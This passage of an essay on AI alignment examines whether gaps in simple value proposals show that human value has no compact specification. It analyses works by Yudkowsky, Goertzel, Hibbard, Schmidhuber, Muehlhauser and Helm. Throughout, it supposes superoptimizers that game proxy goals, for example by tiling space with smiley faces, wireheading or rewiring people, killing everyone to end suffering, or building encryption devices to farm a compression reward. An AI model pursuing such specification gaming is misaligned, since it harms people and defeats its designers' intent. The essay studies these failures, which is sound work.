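# Do the gaps in particular value proposals show that human value has no compact specification?

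## The complexity-of-value thesis and the argument from omissions

The complexity-of-value thesis, a claim from the theory of AI safety, holds that no simple, directly stated goal would make a powerful AI bring about an acceptably good future. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, developed it in essays from 2007 onwards. According to his *Complex Value Systems in Friendly AI* (2011), people who first hear of the problem of building a safe superintelligent machine commonly propose a simple design that they think is sufficient, such as a machine that makes people smile, maximizes pleasure, or promotes joy, growth and choice. Critics usually reply by naming something people care about that the proposal leaves out. After enough of these exchanges, many readers conclude that every short proposal will fail in the same way. That conclusion is much stronger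 than any of the replies that led to it, and judging it requires defining some terms.

### Goals, optimizers and two kinds of value

A utility function is a rule that assigns a number to every possible state of the world, with higher numbers for states it ranks as better. One that counts paperclips, for example, gives a world with eleven paperclips a higher number than a world with ten. The definition doesn't require the rule to be short, and Yudkowsky points out in *Fake Utility Functions* (2007) that it can have any number of terms.

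An optimizer is a system that searches for the actions or outcomes that score highest on its goal, as a chess program searches for the move most likely to win. The optimizers that matter here are far more capable than a chess program. In *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, Muehlhauser and Helm (2012) call them "machine superoptimizers" because the word "intelligent" makes people think of honesty and modesty, which don't follow from being good at reaching goals. A superoptimizer built to make paperclips would not stop once it had made some sufficient number. Muehlhauser and Helm compare such a machine to a genie that has the power to reach its goal by methods nobody expected and follows the goal exactly as written, with no common sense to fill the gaps.

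The other distinction is between terminal value, which a thing has for its own sake, and instrumental value, which it has because of what it brings about. Money is instrumentally valuable to someone who wants it only to buy concert tickets, while enjoying the concert may be valuable in itself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Value* (2002) illustrates the difference with a chain of questions about why it is good to help people in need. It is good because their needs are then met, and that is good perhaps because it pleases them. Eventually the only answer left is "it just is", and whatever the chain has reached by then has terminal value, which philosophers more often call "intrinsic" value.

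The distinction between valuing freedom for itself and valuing it as a means to happiness can be hard to see with a weak optimizer. A little more freedom often makes a person a little happier, so a machine with the goal of happiness and little power to change the world might well promote freedom. Yudkowsky argues in *Complexity of value* that a powerful machine with the same goal would compare freedom with every other route to happiness, and would end up with a large number of brains set to maximum happiness because that is a better means to its goal. So a proposer who defends a happiness goal by saying that happy people need freedom has to show that freedom is the best means available, not just that it is sometimes useful.

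### Short in words, short in bits

To say that a goal is "simple" calls for a measure of simplicity, and the one in use comes from computer science. Take these two strings of digits:

- 01010101010101010101010101010101
- 01101000111010110010110111000101

Suppose each string continues in the same manner for a million digits. One line of code can produce the patterned string by printing "01" five hundred thousand times. If the other string came from tossing a coin, almost certainly no program much shorter than the string itself can produce it, because the program has to contain the digits. The Kolmogorov complexity of an object is the length of the shortest program that produces it. This length depends on the programming language, but only up to a fixed number of bits, since a program in one general-purpose language can run in another with a translator attached.

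Anyone can show that an object is simple by writing a short program for it, but showing that an object is complex is much harder. No algorithm computes Kolmogorov complexity in general, and for any fixed set of mathematical axioms there is a threshold such that the axioms cannot prove that any particular string's complexity exceeds it.

The complexity of a goal is the length of the shortest program that computes its utility function. The length of the English sentence describing the goal is a poor guide to this number. Yudkowsky's essay *Occam's Razor* explains why. A speaker uses labels for concepts the listener already has, so most of the complexity is in the listener's brain and very little is in the sentence. "A witch did it" is a short explanation of anything, but shortening it to a single made-up word would not make the explanation simpler, because someone would first have to tell the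 listener what the word meant. The essay also compares two explanations of lightning. Telling a person that Thor was angry takes a moment and teaching them Maxwell's equations takes a long time, yet a program that simulates the equations is far shorter than one that simulates an angry mind.

A programmer writing a goal for a machine has no such listener. Bostrom (2014) observes in *Superintelligence* that no computer language has "happiness" among its basic terms. Defining the word through other human concepts is not enough, because the definition must eventually be written in terms of mathematical operations and the contents of memory registers.

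"Joy, growth and choice" is a good test case. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel named these as three essential values in *Joy, Growth and Choice* (2009), a chapter of a manifesto on how to live, and he had to explain each one. Growth is the creation of new patterns out of old ones, with enough continuity that the old patterns expand instead of simply being replaced. Joy is the feeling of increasing unity, togetherness and order. Choice requires individual minds that decide things. Goertzel later listed the same three among eight top-level goals for an AI system, in an article on the website of the IEET, a think tank for emerging technologies. In that article, joy is the amount of pleasure that sentient beings across the universe experience. The word "joy" does not specify which meaning is the goal, and an optimizer aiming at pleasure would build a different world from one aiming at a feeling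 of growing unity.

A program for this goal would need code for "pattern", "unity", "pleasure", "sentient being" and "decide". Some of these may need little code. Information theory, for instance, has compact measures of novelty, and Goertzel suggests using one. But "sentient being" has no agreed definition of any length. The three words might therefore stand for a short program or an enormous one, and we cannot tell which by counting words. For the thesis, a specification is compact if it states a goal completely in few bits, including the bits needed to define all its words.

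Goertzel did not intend to write most of these definitions. He suspected that natural language would usually work best, and wanted the machine to treat the words as pointing to concepts in human culture. The machine would then have to get the missing information by studying that culture, because the goal itself would not contain it. The complexity-of-value thesis treats such goals separately.

### What the thesis claims and what it leaves open

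Yudkowsky's fullest statement of the thesis is a wiki article last edited in April 2016. He asks the reader to imagine writing an AI that can't observe humans any further or receive corrective advice once its programmers have finished it. He argues that this AI's preferences would have to contain a large amount of information for its actions to be even adequately right. His shortest version of the thesis is "There's no simple and non-meta solution to AI preferences".

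The complexity-of-value thesis denies that careful programmers could simply write down a good goal. It goes beyond the orthogonality thesis, the better-known claim that a highly capable AI could have almost any goal, including a pointless one. If orthogonality is true, machines will not become good merely by becoming more intelligent, but a good goal might still take little more code than a goal of making as much diamond as possible.

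That statement depends heavily on the word "non-meta", and a reader of Arbital's *Complexity of value*, the same article on an earlier wiki, asked what it meant. Yudkowsky replied that a meta solution adds a level of indirection: the programmer gives the machine a way to find out what people value instead of writing "the goal is X". One of his examples is an AI that learns from labelled cases and asks when it meets an ambiguity. Another is coherent extrapolated volition, his own proposal that an AI should act on what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster and had grown up farther together. "Maximize happiness", with a hand-written rule for recognizing happiness, is a direct, non-meta specification.

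An indirect specification could be quite short without contradicting the thesis, because the machine would get most of its information about value from people after the programmers had finished. Yudkowsky recommends this route in *Complex Value Systems in Friendly AI*, which calls the problem solvable, though not simply, and advises having the machine learn and inherit human values in detail. The thesis also allows for imperfection, since its standard is an adequate share of the value the future could hold under any method of development that people could realistically and acceptably use.

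### Frankena's list

To make the thesis plausible, Yudkowsky cites a list of goods from the philosopher William Frankena's textbook *Ethics* (2nd ed., 1973). The list has eighteen headings, including life, health, pleasure, truth, knowledge, beauty, virtue, love, justice, freedom, security, adventure and a good reputation. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, almost any philosopher who has asked what is good in itself will find their answer represented somewhere on the list, although it doesn't explicitly include the value that some people see in wilderness or animal species.

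Yudkowsky notes that the list has more than one item, and that the items do not seem to reduce to one another when we ask what people want for its own sake. Many of them also have no obvious short definition that would separate their valuable forms from their worthless ones. He thinks the items really are irreducible and lack short definitions, and that nobody could encode the list in a page of Python code.

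Yudkowsky presents Frankena's list as a record of what many cultures and people seem to value, but Frankena offered it as a set of candidates that philosophers consider when they ask what it is rational to desire for its own sake. He said that the items overlap and that others could be added, and then he tried to shorten the list. He set aside the items that concern the overall pattern of a life and concluded that the rest are good because of satisfaction, some kind of excellence, or both.

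Frankena's list is the standard example of irreducible variety, yet he thought much of that variety could be reduced to two words. It is unclear how much this helps a programmer, because by "excellence" Frankena meant meeting the standard appropriate to each activity, and athletics, art, science and moral conduct all have different standards. He also held that kinds of satisfaction such as contentment and beatitude differ too much to be added up on a single scale. Nobody has worked out how many bits it would take to specify his reduction.

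### Three claims under one name

People use "complexity of value" for at least three claims, and evidence for one of them can easily pass for evidence for another.

One claim, about psychology, is that human motivation is complex. The older LessWrong Wiki's *Complexity of value* defines the thesis in nearly these terms, saying that human values have high Kolmogorov complexity. In *Fake Utility Functions*, Yudkowsky treats the claim as a known fact. He writes that a mother does not derive her love for her daughter from some more basic value, and that human beings have many such separate attachments. Muehlhauser and Helm add evidence from neuroscience suggesting that the brain values things through at least two interacting processes, one that repeats whatever brought rewards before and one that pursues represented goals. The value it assigns to an object also shifts with factors such as whether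 the person owns it. They also describe an experiment in which men chose the more attractive of two photographed faces and the researchers secretly swapped the photographs. Most of the men then explained why they preferred the face they had rejected. This result shows that people know their own motives poorly, but it is weaker evidence that those motives are complex, since people can be unaware of simple motives too.

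A different claim concerns the values people would endorse in reflective equilibrium, the state in which a person's principles and particular judgements agree after long thought. Those values might or might not be as complex as present desires. Muehlhauser and Helm, who insist that current human values are highly complex, suggest that reflection could make them "simpler and easier to specify", and wonder whether a person free to choose would keep the craving for ice cream. The LessWrong Wiki similarly allows that only some human values may be morally relevant, and that those might form a manageable set. Someone can therefore accept all the psychological findings that human motivation is disordered and still expect ethics to turn out simple.

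The third claim, about design, is that no compact goal that anyone could reliably identify would lead a powerful AI to a good enough future. This is the complexity-of-value thesis proper, and it is partly independent of the other two claims. Even if reflective values were complex, some simple goal might happen to produce an acceptable world, and the design claim would then be false. It would be true, however, if reflective values had a short formula that nobody could reliably recognize.

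### The argument, step by step

A claim about every compact specification is hard to establish directly. Yudkowsky concedes that there is "no central demonstration" that all the proposals must fail, given how many and how varied they are. Readers mostly meet refutations of individual proposals. Muehlhauser and Helm, for example, ask what a superoptimizer would do if its goal were to maximize pleasure, then to minimize suffering, then to satisfy desires. They acknowledge that they cannot show that every moral theory fails, name thirteen they have no space to examine, and invite readers to run the same test on others.

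Written out in full, the reasoning has five steps:

1. A proposal omits something that people value for its own sake.
2. The omission defeats the proposal: a powerful optimizer with that goal would not bring about an acceptably good future.
3. The test was fair: the critic took the proposal as its author meant it, and an optimizer really would produce the outcome the critic described.
4. The proposals that critics have tested represent the ones that nobody has tested.
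5. Therefore every compact specification fails.

Step 1 is the omission objection, which by itself only identifies what a goal leaves out. In step 2, the critic judges the proposal by that omission, usually relying on the idea that value is fragile, so that omitting a small part of it from the goal loses most of the value of the outcome. A critic has to establish steps 1 to 3 separately for each proposal. Step 4 covers all compact specifications and allows the inductive inference from "these proposals failed" to "every compact specification fails".

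Someone can doubt any one of the first four steps and still accept the others. For example, one person might agree that the goal of maximizing pleasure omits friendship and knowledge but think that a universe of intense pleasure would still be good enough. Another might agree that such a universe would be dreadful but object that the critic had replaced the proposer's idea of pleasure with a cruder one. A third might accept the refutation but ask why the failure of pleasure, or of ten more goals like it, is evidence against specifications that no one has thought of yet. These doubts would show only that the failed proposals do not establish the thesis. It could still be true, and it has other support, including an argument from how evolution shaped human desires.

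## How smiles, pleasure, and joy, growth and choice were each refuted

Most of the refutations follow the same procedure. A critic takes the goal, imagines a machine that maximizes it without limit, looks for the highest-scoring outcome that is easiest to produce, and asks whether anyone would want it. Critics have done this with goals built from smiles, pleasure and the compression of data, and Ben Goertzel did it with simpler goals before he settled on joy, growth and choice. The results are nearly always grim. But a goal can produce a grim result without omitting any value, and the argument from omissions depends on cases where a value is missing.

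### The test

Muehlhauser and Helm present the test as a story about a "Golem Genie". The genie announces that it will return in fifty years to collect a consistent set of moral principles, which it will enforce throughout the universe until the end of time. If nobody has a set ready, it will adopt the first coherent moral theory anyone states to it. Nobody can call it off afterwards, just as nobody can give further advice to the AI in the complexity-of-value thesis once its programmers have finished.

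Arbital's *Unforeseen maximum* sets out the logic in symbols, where U is the proposed utility function and Π is the set of all the machine's options. The proposer has a good option in mind, π₁, and believes that nothing else in Π scores higher on U. The critic has to find an option π₂ in Π that people would reject and for which U(π₂) > U(π₁).

A critic who finds an outcome that scores higher than the one the proposer intended has shown that the proposer was wrong about what the machine would do. The critic hasn't shown what it would do instead, because a third outcome might score higher still and be pleasant. Critics generally assume that the highest-scoring outcome resembles their example, because using less matter for each instance of what the goal counts allows more instances. Suppose a goal counts smiles, and each smile uses an amount of matter c. A machine with an amount of matter R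 can make R/c smiles, so it scores highest by making the kind of smile with the smallest c. A human body contains about 7 × 10²⁷ atoms. If a tiny picture of a smiling face takes a million atoms, the matter in one person would make 7 × 10²¹ pictures. If the goal counts those pictures as smiles, the machine would score far higher by making them than by using the same matter for living people. The same reasoning applies to any goal that adds up instances of something.

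Goals that don't call for maximizing a total can be met by other kinds of shortcuts. Muehlhauser and Helm suggest that a machine whose goal is to minimize human suffering would find a way to kill everyone painlessly, since people who don't exist can't suffer.

### Smiles

The proposal about smiles comes from a plan to make machines love people. In *Super-intelligent Machines*, the computer scientist Bill Hibbard (2001) argued against controlling machines through laws like Isaac Asimov's, one of which forbids a robot to injure a human being. He wrote that laws are always ambiguous, and he worried about "a super-intelligent lawyer looking for loopholes". He proposed giving machines emotions instead, by which he meant the values that reinforce or discourage behavior as a machine learns. Engineers would first build simple machines that learn to recognize happiness and unhappiness in people's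 faces, voices and body language. They would then hard-wire what these machines learned into a much more intelligent machine, which would be positively reinforced when people were happy and negatively reinforced when they were unhappy.

Hibbard also suggested that the machine could learn to predict people's future happiness and could value measures of their quality of life, such as health and wealth. He said it should have no interests of its own. Like his critics, he looked for ways his idea could go wrong, and he warned that a machine that maximized average happiness might learn to cause the deaths of unhappy people. He wanted the machine to act like a mother who values each of her children and puts her energy where they need it.

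Yudkowsky gave a short version of the objection in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), where he wrote that an AI trained to make humans smile might end up covering the solar system with tiny smiley faces. He developed it into a two-step argument against Hibbard's plan in the essay *Magical Categories* (2008).

Yudkowsky begins with how a machine learns what a smile is. Programmers show it pictures, labelling smiles as positive examples and frowns, cats, boats and cars as negative ones. The concept "human smile" fits all the labels, but so does a broader concept that includes molecule-sized models of smiling faces, because none of those appeared in training. To give a sense of how many concepts would fit, he considers black-and-white pictures 256 pixels on a side. Each has 65,536 pixels, so there are 2^65,536 possible pictures. A concept divides all those pictures into smiles and non-smiles,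 and there are 2^(2^65,536) ways to do that. Without some prior bias towards certain concepts, a machine would need the label of every possible picture before it could settle on one.

Yudkowsky illustrates the danger with a story about a neural network that the US Army wanted to use to spot camouflaged tanks, though he could not trace the story to an original source. The network sorted the researchers' photographs perfectly but did no better than chance on the Army's. The researchers had photographed the tanks on cloudy days and the empty forest on sunny ones, so the network had learned to recognize the weather.

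The count shows that labelled pictures alone can't settle the concept, but not that a machine would be likely to choose one that includes molecular smiley faces. Children face the same enormous number of concepts and still learn what a smile is, because human brains favor some concepts over others from the start. Hibbard expected a superintelligence to make such distinctions better than we do. He also complained that Yudkowsky had assumed a poor implementation of an idea that Hibbard had since moved beyond.

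The other step of the objection applies even if the machine's concept of a smile matches Hibbard's exactly. While the machine is weak, it can produce smiles only by pleasing its programmers, and it seems to work well. Once it is powerful enough, Yudkowsky argues, it can wire people's faces into permanent smiles and start making copies. In ordinary life a smile is decent evidence of happiness because few people have the means or the motive to produce smiles without happiness, but the powerful machine has both.

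Hibbard's full plan is harder to cheat than one that checks only faces, because the recognizer would also check voices, and a person with a wired smile might still sound miserable. The critic then has to describe an outcome that passes every check, such as people whom the machine has drugged or operated on until they look, sound and move as if they were happy. That would presumably take more resources than wiring smiles, though perhaps fewer than making billions of people content. In 2004 Hibbard changed the plan so that people's expressions of agreement would reinforce the machine's definition of happiness. Yudkowsky replied that the machine would then mass-produce things that it classed as programmers saying "Yes, that's happiness!" about hydrogen atoms, which are easy to make.

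The smiles case is an awkward test of a thesis about compact goals, whether or not it succeeds as an objection to Hibbard. "Make people happy" is short in words, but Hibbard wanted a recognizer trained on many human examples, and the trained recognizer might take up many bits.

### Pleasure

Pleasure looks like a better goal than smiles, because Hibbard wanted the smiles to indicate happiness. Hedonistic utilitarians hold that pleasure is the only thing good in itself, and that the best world has the greatest balance of pleasure over pain. If they are right, a machine that maximized real pleasure would be maximizing the value itself rather than a sign of it.

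Muehlhauser and Helm try more than one definition of pleasure, since the machine's behavior would depend on the one its programmers chose. Some neuroscientists think pleasure is a "gloss" that small brain regions called hedonic hotspots add to otherwise neutral sensations, rather than a sensation itself. A machine with this definition could use drugs or surgery to add the maximum gloss to everything people feel. It could also rebuild human brains to get the maximum gloss from one easily supplied experience, such as lying still on the ground.

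A broader definition of pleasure would count anything that works as a reward signal, whether in a brain or in a computer. The machine could then fill its surroundings with trillions of tiny minds, each with its reward signal at the highest possible number. Muehlhauser and Helm conclude from our dislike of such worlds that pleasure is not the only thing we value.

The two definitions don't support that conclusion equally well. A hedonist can dismiss the world of high reward signals by saying that a large number in a computer's memory isn't pleasure unless somebody feels it. On that view, the programmers defined pleasure badly, much as Hibbard's critics say he chose a bad measure of happiness. The hedonist can't say this about the people lying on the ground, who feel as much pleasure as a human brain can hold, so if that world is bad, it must be missing something other than pleasure.

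Muehlhauser and Helm compare one of their cases to the experience machine, a thought experiment from Robert Nozick's *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). Nozick imagines a machine that can give people any experiences they would like. A person inside would experience writing a great novel or making a friend while floating in a tank with electrodes attached to their brain, and would believe it was all really happening. People could choose in advance what their lives in the tank would contain. Nobody would have to stay outside for the sake of others, because the others could plug in too. Nozick asks whether you would plug in for life.

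He thought there were good reasons to refuse. People want to do certain things, not only to have the experience of doing them. They also want to be a certain kind of person, and he doubted that someone who had floated in a tank for years could be courageous or kind.

Nozick's experience machine is a more careful test than a universe of tiny minds. Life in the tank can match the best life outside in every experience it contains, so a person who prefers the life outside must care about something besides experience. The test is also gentler, because the machine offers at least the feeling of friendships, adventures and novels. A superoptimizer with the goal of pleasure would have no reason to supply this variety if repeating a single moment gave as much pleasure with fewer resources, and it could remove any tendency to boredom. In both Nozick's case and Muehlhauser and Helm's, a refusal shows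 that something is missing from the goal but not how much. Two or three more terms might be enough, and the goal could still be short.

Arbital's article on complexity of value describes a conversation that suggests the list would be longer. A programmer tries to explain "worthwhile happiness" to an AI, which first suggests a universe full of tiny learning algorithms receiving high rewards. After more explanation and several sets of labelled examples, it suggests a human brain with a wire in its pleasure center, and then a person living in a perfect simulation. The programmer explains that relationships should be real rather than hallucinated, and the AI asks what makes a relationship good. It keeps asking because each answer contains a preference it couldn't have worked out from the earlier ones. Yudkowsky calls this "a very bad example" that may still give a useful intuition. Because he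 wrote both sides of the conversation, it illustrates his claim that the answers are independent but isn't evidence for it.

Muehlhauser and Helm think that a machine told to satisfy people's desires, rather than give them pleasure, would change what they want. A person's preferences are often inconsistent, so no world could satisfy them all, and satisfying one person often means frustrating another. The machine could avoid both problems by rewiring everyone to want only to lie quietly on the ground.

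### Complexity and compression

Other people have looked for the goal in mathematics. In *Fake Utility Functions*, Yudkowsky describes people who think a superintelligence needs only to value complexity. The best-developed related idea is in *Driven by Compression Progress* (2008), where the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber uses it to explain curiosity, art, science and jokes.

Schmidhuber starts with an observer who stores everything it senses and tries to compress the record. The fewer bits the observer needs to encode something, the more beautiful it is to that observer. Beauty soon becomes dull, however, so he defines interestingness as the rate at which beauty increases. If B is the subjective beauty of some data D to an observer, then

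I(D) ∝ ∂B(D)/∂t

where t is time. A dark room is easy to compress, but it stays exactly as easy as it was, so its interestingness is zero. A screen of random noise is impossible to compress and also stays that way, so it is equally dull. Data become interesting when the observer is in the middle of finding a pattern in them. Newton's law of gravity was a large step of this kind, because a short formula compressed a vast number of observations of falling objects. Schmidhuber proposes to give machines a reward in proportion to the number of bits they save, so that they will look for patterns that nobody has found yet.

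The reward for compression is one of two rewards in Schmidhuber's paper. He writes that the real goal of many systems is to solve problems that come from outside, and he treats curiosity as a generally useful drive that helps them do it. His theory covers only the rewards of learning, so he sets aside the pleasure of a hot bath on a cold day and the beauty a song may have for someone who associates it with a first kiss.

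According to Arbital, Schmidhuber proposed gain in compression as the best and most moral utility function for an AI at the 2009 Singularity Summit, and he expected it to lead the AI to do science and make art. Yudkowsky answered from the audience that the AI could gain compression more easily by building devices that invent secret keys, use them to encrypt very regular strings of 1s and 0s, and later reveal the keys.

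Suppose a device encrypts a million 1s with a key 256 bits long. Without the key, the output looks random, and storing it takes about a million bits. When the device reveals the key, the AI can replace the whole output with the key, a short decryption program and the instruction "print a million 1s". That saves nearly a million bits, and the AI can repeat the process with another device. Discovering a new law of physics might save more bits, but it could take centuries.

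Schmidhuber could reply that an AI that had seen a few of these devices would know the trick, so its method of compression would not improve much when it met the next one. If the reward depended on improvements in the method and not on the number of bits saved, the hundredth device might earn the AI almost nothing. The critic would then have to find another example, such as a series of artificial puzzles that each taught the AI something new and useless. It may be impossible to rule out all such puzzles without saying which discoveries are worth making.

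### Joy, growth and choice

Goertzel (2004) reached his three goals by refuting simpler ones. *Encouraging a Positive Transcension* begins with "Cosmic Hedonism", the goal of maximizing the total happiness in the universe. He objects that the universe might become a single wave of bliss in which mind, life and everything else we know had disappeared, a problem he calls the "universal orgasm".

Goertzel therefore added growth, which he defined as an increase in the amount and complexity of patterns in the universe. Constant bliss would no longer satisfy the goal, because it produces no new patterns. But joy and growth together would still permit a machine to painlessly destroy unhappy or unproductive minds and replace them with better ones. Humans are far from maximally happy, and Goertzel thought a universe run on these two values would probably not keep us.

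So Goertzel adds choice, meaning that sentient beings should be free to decide their own destinies, even if they prefer unhappiness or stagnation. The full goal is to maximize happiness, growth and choice. Because no outcome is likely to maximize all three, the machine would have to weigh them, and Goertzel doesn't give any weights, though he notes that different weights on happiness and growth would lead to different outcomes.

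Philip Sutton, who read an early draft, objected that Goertzel had left out the preservation of what already exists. Goertzel agreed that it was missing but said he didn't consider it a basic value. He was fond of his family, his Jimi Hendrix CDs and pinon pine trees, but he thought it enough that people should be able to choose to keep such things. He added that the universe is large, so it may be possible to preserve the most important patterns and create new ones with the rest. This is reassuring only if the machine has a fixed amount of growth to achieve. A machine that maximizes growth has no stopping point, so after using up the spare matter it would turn to the pine trees, unless people's choice to keep them carried enough weight.

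Goertzel argued for the same three values in his book *The Hidden Pattern* and returned to them in a 2011 blog post, *Joy, Growth and Choice (revisited, hopefully clarified)*. He defines growth as the change from present possibility into future actuality, as when a seed becomes a plant. He defines choice as the change from future possibility into present actuality, which happens when only some of the things that might occur do. He writes of joy that it "just is."

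A critic can't run the test on this last term, because there is nothing for the machine to maximize. Goertzel recognized this in 2004, when he wrote that defining happiness is a serious problem and that the goal could be to find out what happiness is and then maximize it. The two definitions of joy in his other writings don't solve this problem, since they would give the machine different targets. The 2011 definition of choice also covers a plant's growth, since the seed and its surroundings determine which of many possible plants will exist. In the 2004 proposal, choice protected people from a machine that could find a better use for their atoms, but a definition that plants can satisfy doesn't obviously provide that protection.

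### Which failures are omissions

Whether a failed goal has omitted a value depends on who would object to the outcome. Someone who cared only about happiness would be horrified by a galaxy of molecular smiley faces, because it contains no happiness. The smiles goal therefore fails even if happiness is the only value. Its fault is using a poor proxy, a measurable stand-in that no longer matches the intended value when a powerful machine optimizes for it.

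The same person would have no complaint about a universe of real and endless bliss. Anyone who objects has to appeal to some other value, such as friendship or contact with reality. This is an omission in the strict sense, because the machine has produced exactly what the goal specified and something people value for its own sake is still missing.

The goal of joy, growth and choice is incomplete until someone defines "joy". Nobody yet knows what the machine would produce, so we can't say who would object. A critic who says the goal leaves out love may be right, or the definition of "joy" may turn out to include love.

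Some proposals, such as compression, fail in more than one way. Compression is a poor proxy for scientific discovery, because a person who cared only about discovery would reject Yudkowsky's encryption devices. If compression is meant to be all that matters, it also leaves out the hot bath and the first kiss.

These differences affect how much each case supports the argument from omissions. Pleasure supports its first step, but smiles do not. The smiles case might support the complexity-of-value thesis in another way, if even a single value such as happiness has no short definition that a machine couldn't exploit. But that would be a claim about the length of one value's definition, and a person could accept it while believing that humans have only one value. An undefined term supports neither claim, because its definition could be long or short.

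### Missing goods as means

When critics name a value that a proposed goal leaves out, defenders often reply that the machine would promote it anyway as a means to that goal. In *Fake Utility Functions*, for example, someone asks what would happen to a mother's love for her children if a superintelligence cared only about complexity. The defender answers that the relationship between parent and child is very complicated, so the superintelligence would encourage mothers to love their children.

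Yudkowsky replies, much as he does to the claim that happy people need freedom, that the machine would then check whether anything else was more complex than parental love. If "complexity" meant Kolmogorov complexity, a long record of coin tosses would score very high.

He also thinks the defender has the justification backwards. If complexity were all that mattered, we would value parental love only because it increased complexity, and we would stop valuing it if it became simpler. A defender who recommends complexity because it leads mothers to love their daughters is treating the love as what matters. This seems right about what the defender values, but it doesn't settle whether complexity would work as a goal. Someone could admit that complexity is only a tool for producing love and still think it a reliable one. To answer them, the critic has to find an easier way to increase complexity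 that doesn't produce love.

Goertzel used the same defense for compassion. In 2004 he considered making it a fourth value but decided that it would follow from the others. He argued that among beings who respect one another's choices and want to spread joy and growth, being good to others is generally an effective way to get their help. He thought compassion had similarly evolved in small tribes because people there survived better if they kept one another alive and healthy. He expected only moderate compassion to arise this way, and found it harder to see how it would evolve in a society as large as modern America.

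*Fake Utility Functions* and *Magical Categories* don't discuss Goertzel's three values, so this example uses Yudkowsky's method but is not his. Suppose joy means pleasure, growth means the amount of new pattern, and choice means decisions by sentient beings. A machine could build enormous numbers of the simplest minds that can feel pleasure and make decisions. Each would live in constant bliss while choosing which of two new strings of digits to add to an ever-growing archive. Compassion would serve no purpose in this world, because the minds wouldn't need help from one another when the machine supplied everything, and the machine wouldn't need to win their cooperation when it had built them to cooperate.

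Existing people would also have choices that count, and they would presumably choose to stay alive and keep their planet. But when the wills of two beings conflict, Goertzel sides with the one whose choice will lead to greater happiness and growth overall. If the small minds choose to turn the Earth into more archive, his rule favors them.

Goertzel could answer, and many people would agree, that these minds have no real joy and make no real choices. But he would then have to say what real joy and real choice require, and he admits that choice is as much "a can of worms" as happiness. Each requirement would make the specification longer, though nobody knows by how much.

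In the 2011 post he offers the same defense for Reflection and Self. By "Reflection" he means the appearance of the whole within a part, as when a mind contains a rough model of itself. He decides he doesn't need to add it to the list, because it is such a powerful tool for growth that anyone who advocates growth will get it too. He argues that growth eventually leads to intelligence, and that reflection in an intelligent system produces a self. A universe with selves in it wouldn't lose them, he adds, since that would be shrinkage.

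This is a stronger case than the one about parental love. A machine that has to keep producing new patterns would probably do better with an accurate model of itself, and it isn't obvious what could replace that model using fewer resources. If growth meant only the amount of new pattern, a simple program that printed longer and longer strings might be enough. Goertzel doesn't want that kind of growth, and says that choice selects "interesting structures" from what growth produces. Finding interesting structures may well require intelligence, which may well require a self. But the machine's own self could be enough for growth. People value having selves of their own, and Goertzel's argument gives the machine no reason to keep billions of human selves if it can produce more new patterns without them.

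## Whether leaving out one value is enough to defeat a proposal

Suppose a critic has shown that a goal omits something people value for its own sake, and that a machine with this goal would have no reason to supply it as a means. The future would then lack one good thing but might contain many others. It might still be good overall, just as a city without an opera house can still be a fine place to live. To show that the goal would lead to a bad future, the critic needs a reason to think that the missing value is more like drinking water, which a city needs to be a good place to live, whatever else it has. The reason critics usually give is that value is fragile.

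### The fragility claim

The LessWrong Wiki explains the fragility of value by analogy with dialing a telephone number. Someone who gets nine of a friend's ten digits right doesn't reach someone 90% similar to the friend. Similarly, a goal that contains most of human value might produce a future that most people would find unacceptable.

Yudkowsky has also put the claim in terms of length. In *An Even Deeper Atheism*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith quotes him as saying that if you began to mutate an exact 1000-byte specification of worthwhile happiness, the value that the resulting AI created would fall off rapidly. An AI with 950 of the bytes intact would create 95% of the value if the loss were proportional to the damage, but it might create almost none if happiness is fragile.

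Telephone numbers are an extreme case, because people with similar numbers needn't be similar in any other way. With street addresses, someone who gets the house number slightly wrong ends up only a few doors away. A part of a specification that takes up few bytes can carry most of the value or hardly any. Fifty bytes might hold the rule that the happy minds must be conscious, or they might hold the last few decimal places of the weight on friendship.

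In *Value is Fragile* (2009), Yudkowsky writes that "Not every single blow will shatter all value", but he thinks there is more than one case where leaving out a single value would. He describes three. A mind without boredom might repeat one experience forever. A mind that valued the feelings of discovery and love, but didn't care whether they were about anything real, would become its own experience machine. A mind that valued everything except subjective experience might make real discoveries with nobody there to enjoy them, although Yudkowsky isn't sure that such a mind is possible.

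A critic who relies on fragility therefore has to show that a particular proposal omits one of the critical values. Showing that it omits adventure or a good reputation, both on Frankena's list, wouldn't be enough.

This limited version of the claim is easier to believe, but it creates a problem for the complexity-of-value thesis. In *In Praise of Boredom*, Yudkowsky names sympathy, boredom and consciousness as the three most important human qualities, though he calls making any such list a fool's errand. He thinks that losing one of them would lose most of the expected value of the future, and that we might want to befriend aliens who had evolved just these few. If so few values account for so much of the worth, a goal that contained only those might be good enough, and it might be short. The thesis would then depend on how many bits it takes to define sympathy, boredom and consciousness.

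### A future without boredom

Yudkowsky's main example is a mind with nearly the whole specification of human value but without our desire not to do the same thing over and over. It finds the best experience it can and replays it everywhere it can reach until the end of time.

How bad this future would be depends on what a repeated experience is worth. Suppose the mind has enough resources for a billion experiences, each worth one unit when it is new. If every replay is worth as much as the original, the total is a billion units, and leaving out boredom loses no value. If replays are worth nothing, the total is one unit, a billionth of what was possible. Most people's views probably fall somewhere in between. Carlsmith reports that some of his friends have values under which endless repetition, or life in an experience machine, would be acceptable. He isn't a fan of experience machines himself,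 but he thinks it would be worth giving up a lot to get a universe full of bliss instead of paperclips.

Boredom is also hard to define. People want to get bored with replaying one level of a video game, even if the colors of the pixels change slightly each time, but they don't want to get bored with breathing, which is the same motion for decades. As a first approximation, Yudkowsky suggests that we should seek novelty in activities at a middle level, above processes such as breathing and below stable commitments such as learning from observation. He counts an activity as novel if it teaches us something we didn't know.

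Readers of *In Praise of Boredom* doubted that Yudkowsky's definition described ordinary human boredom. One pointed out that many people are happy to keep winning in the same way year after year, and another that plenty of people enjoy bowling. A programmer who wrote this definition into a machine might deprive these people of something they like.

Some people think the programmer could leave boredom out because a capable agent with almost any goal would acquire some version of it as a means to that goal. An agent that always uses the first method it finds will miss better ones, so it has to explore, and on this view boredom is what exploration feels like.

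Yudkowsky replies that a machine would explore only as long as exploring served its goal. A paperclip maximizer, for example, would put some resources into looking for better ways to gather material and make paperclips, while always repeating the best method it knew. As the search brought smaller improvements, it would shift resources from searching to making paperclips.

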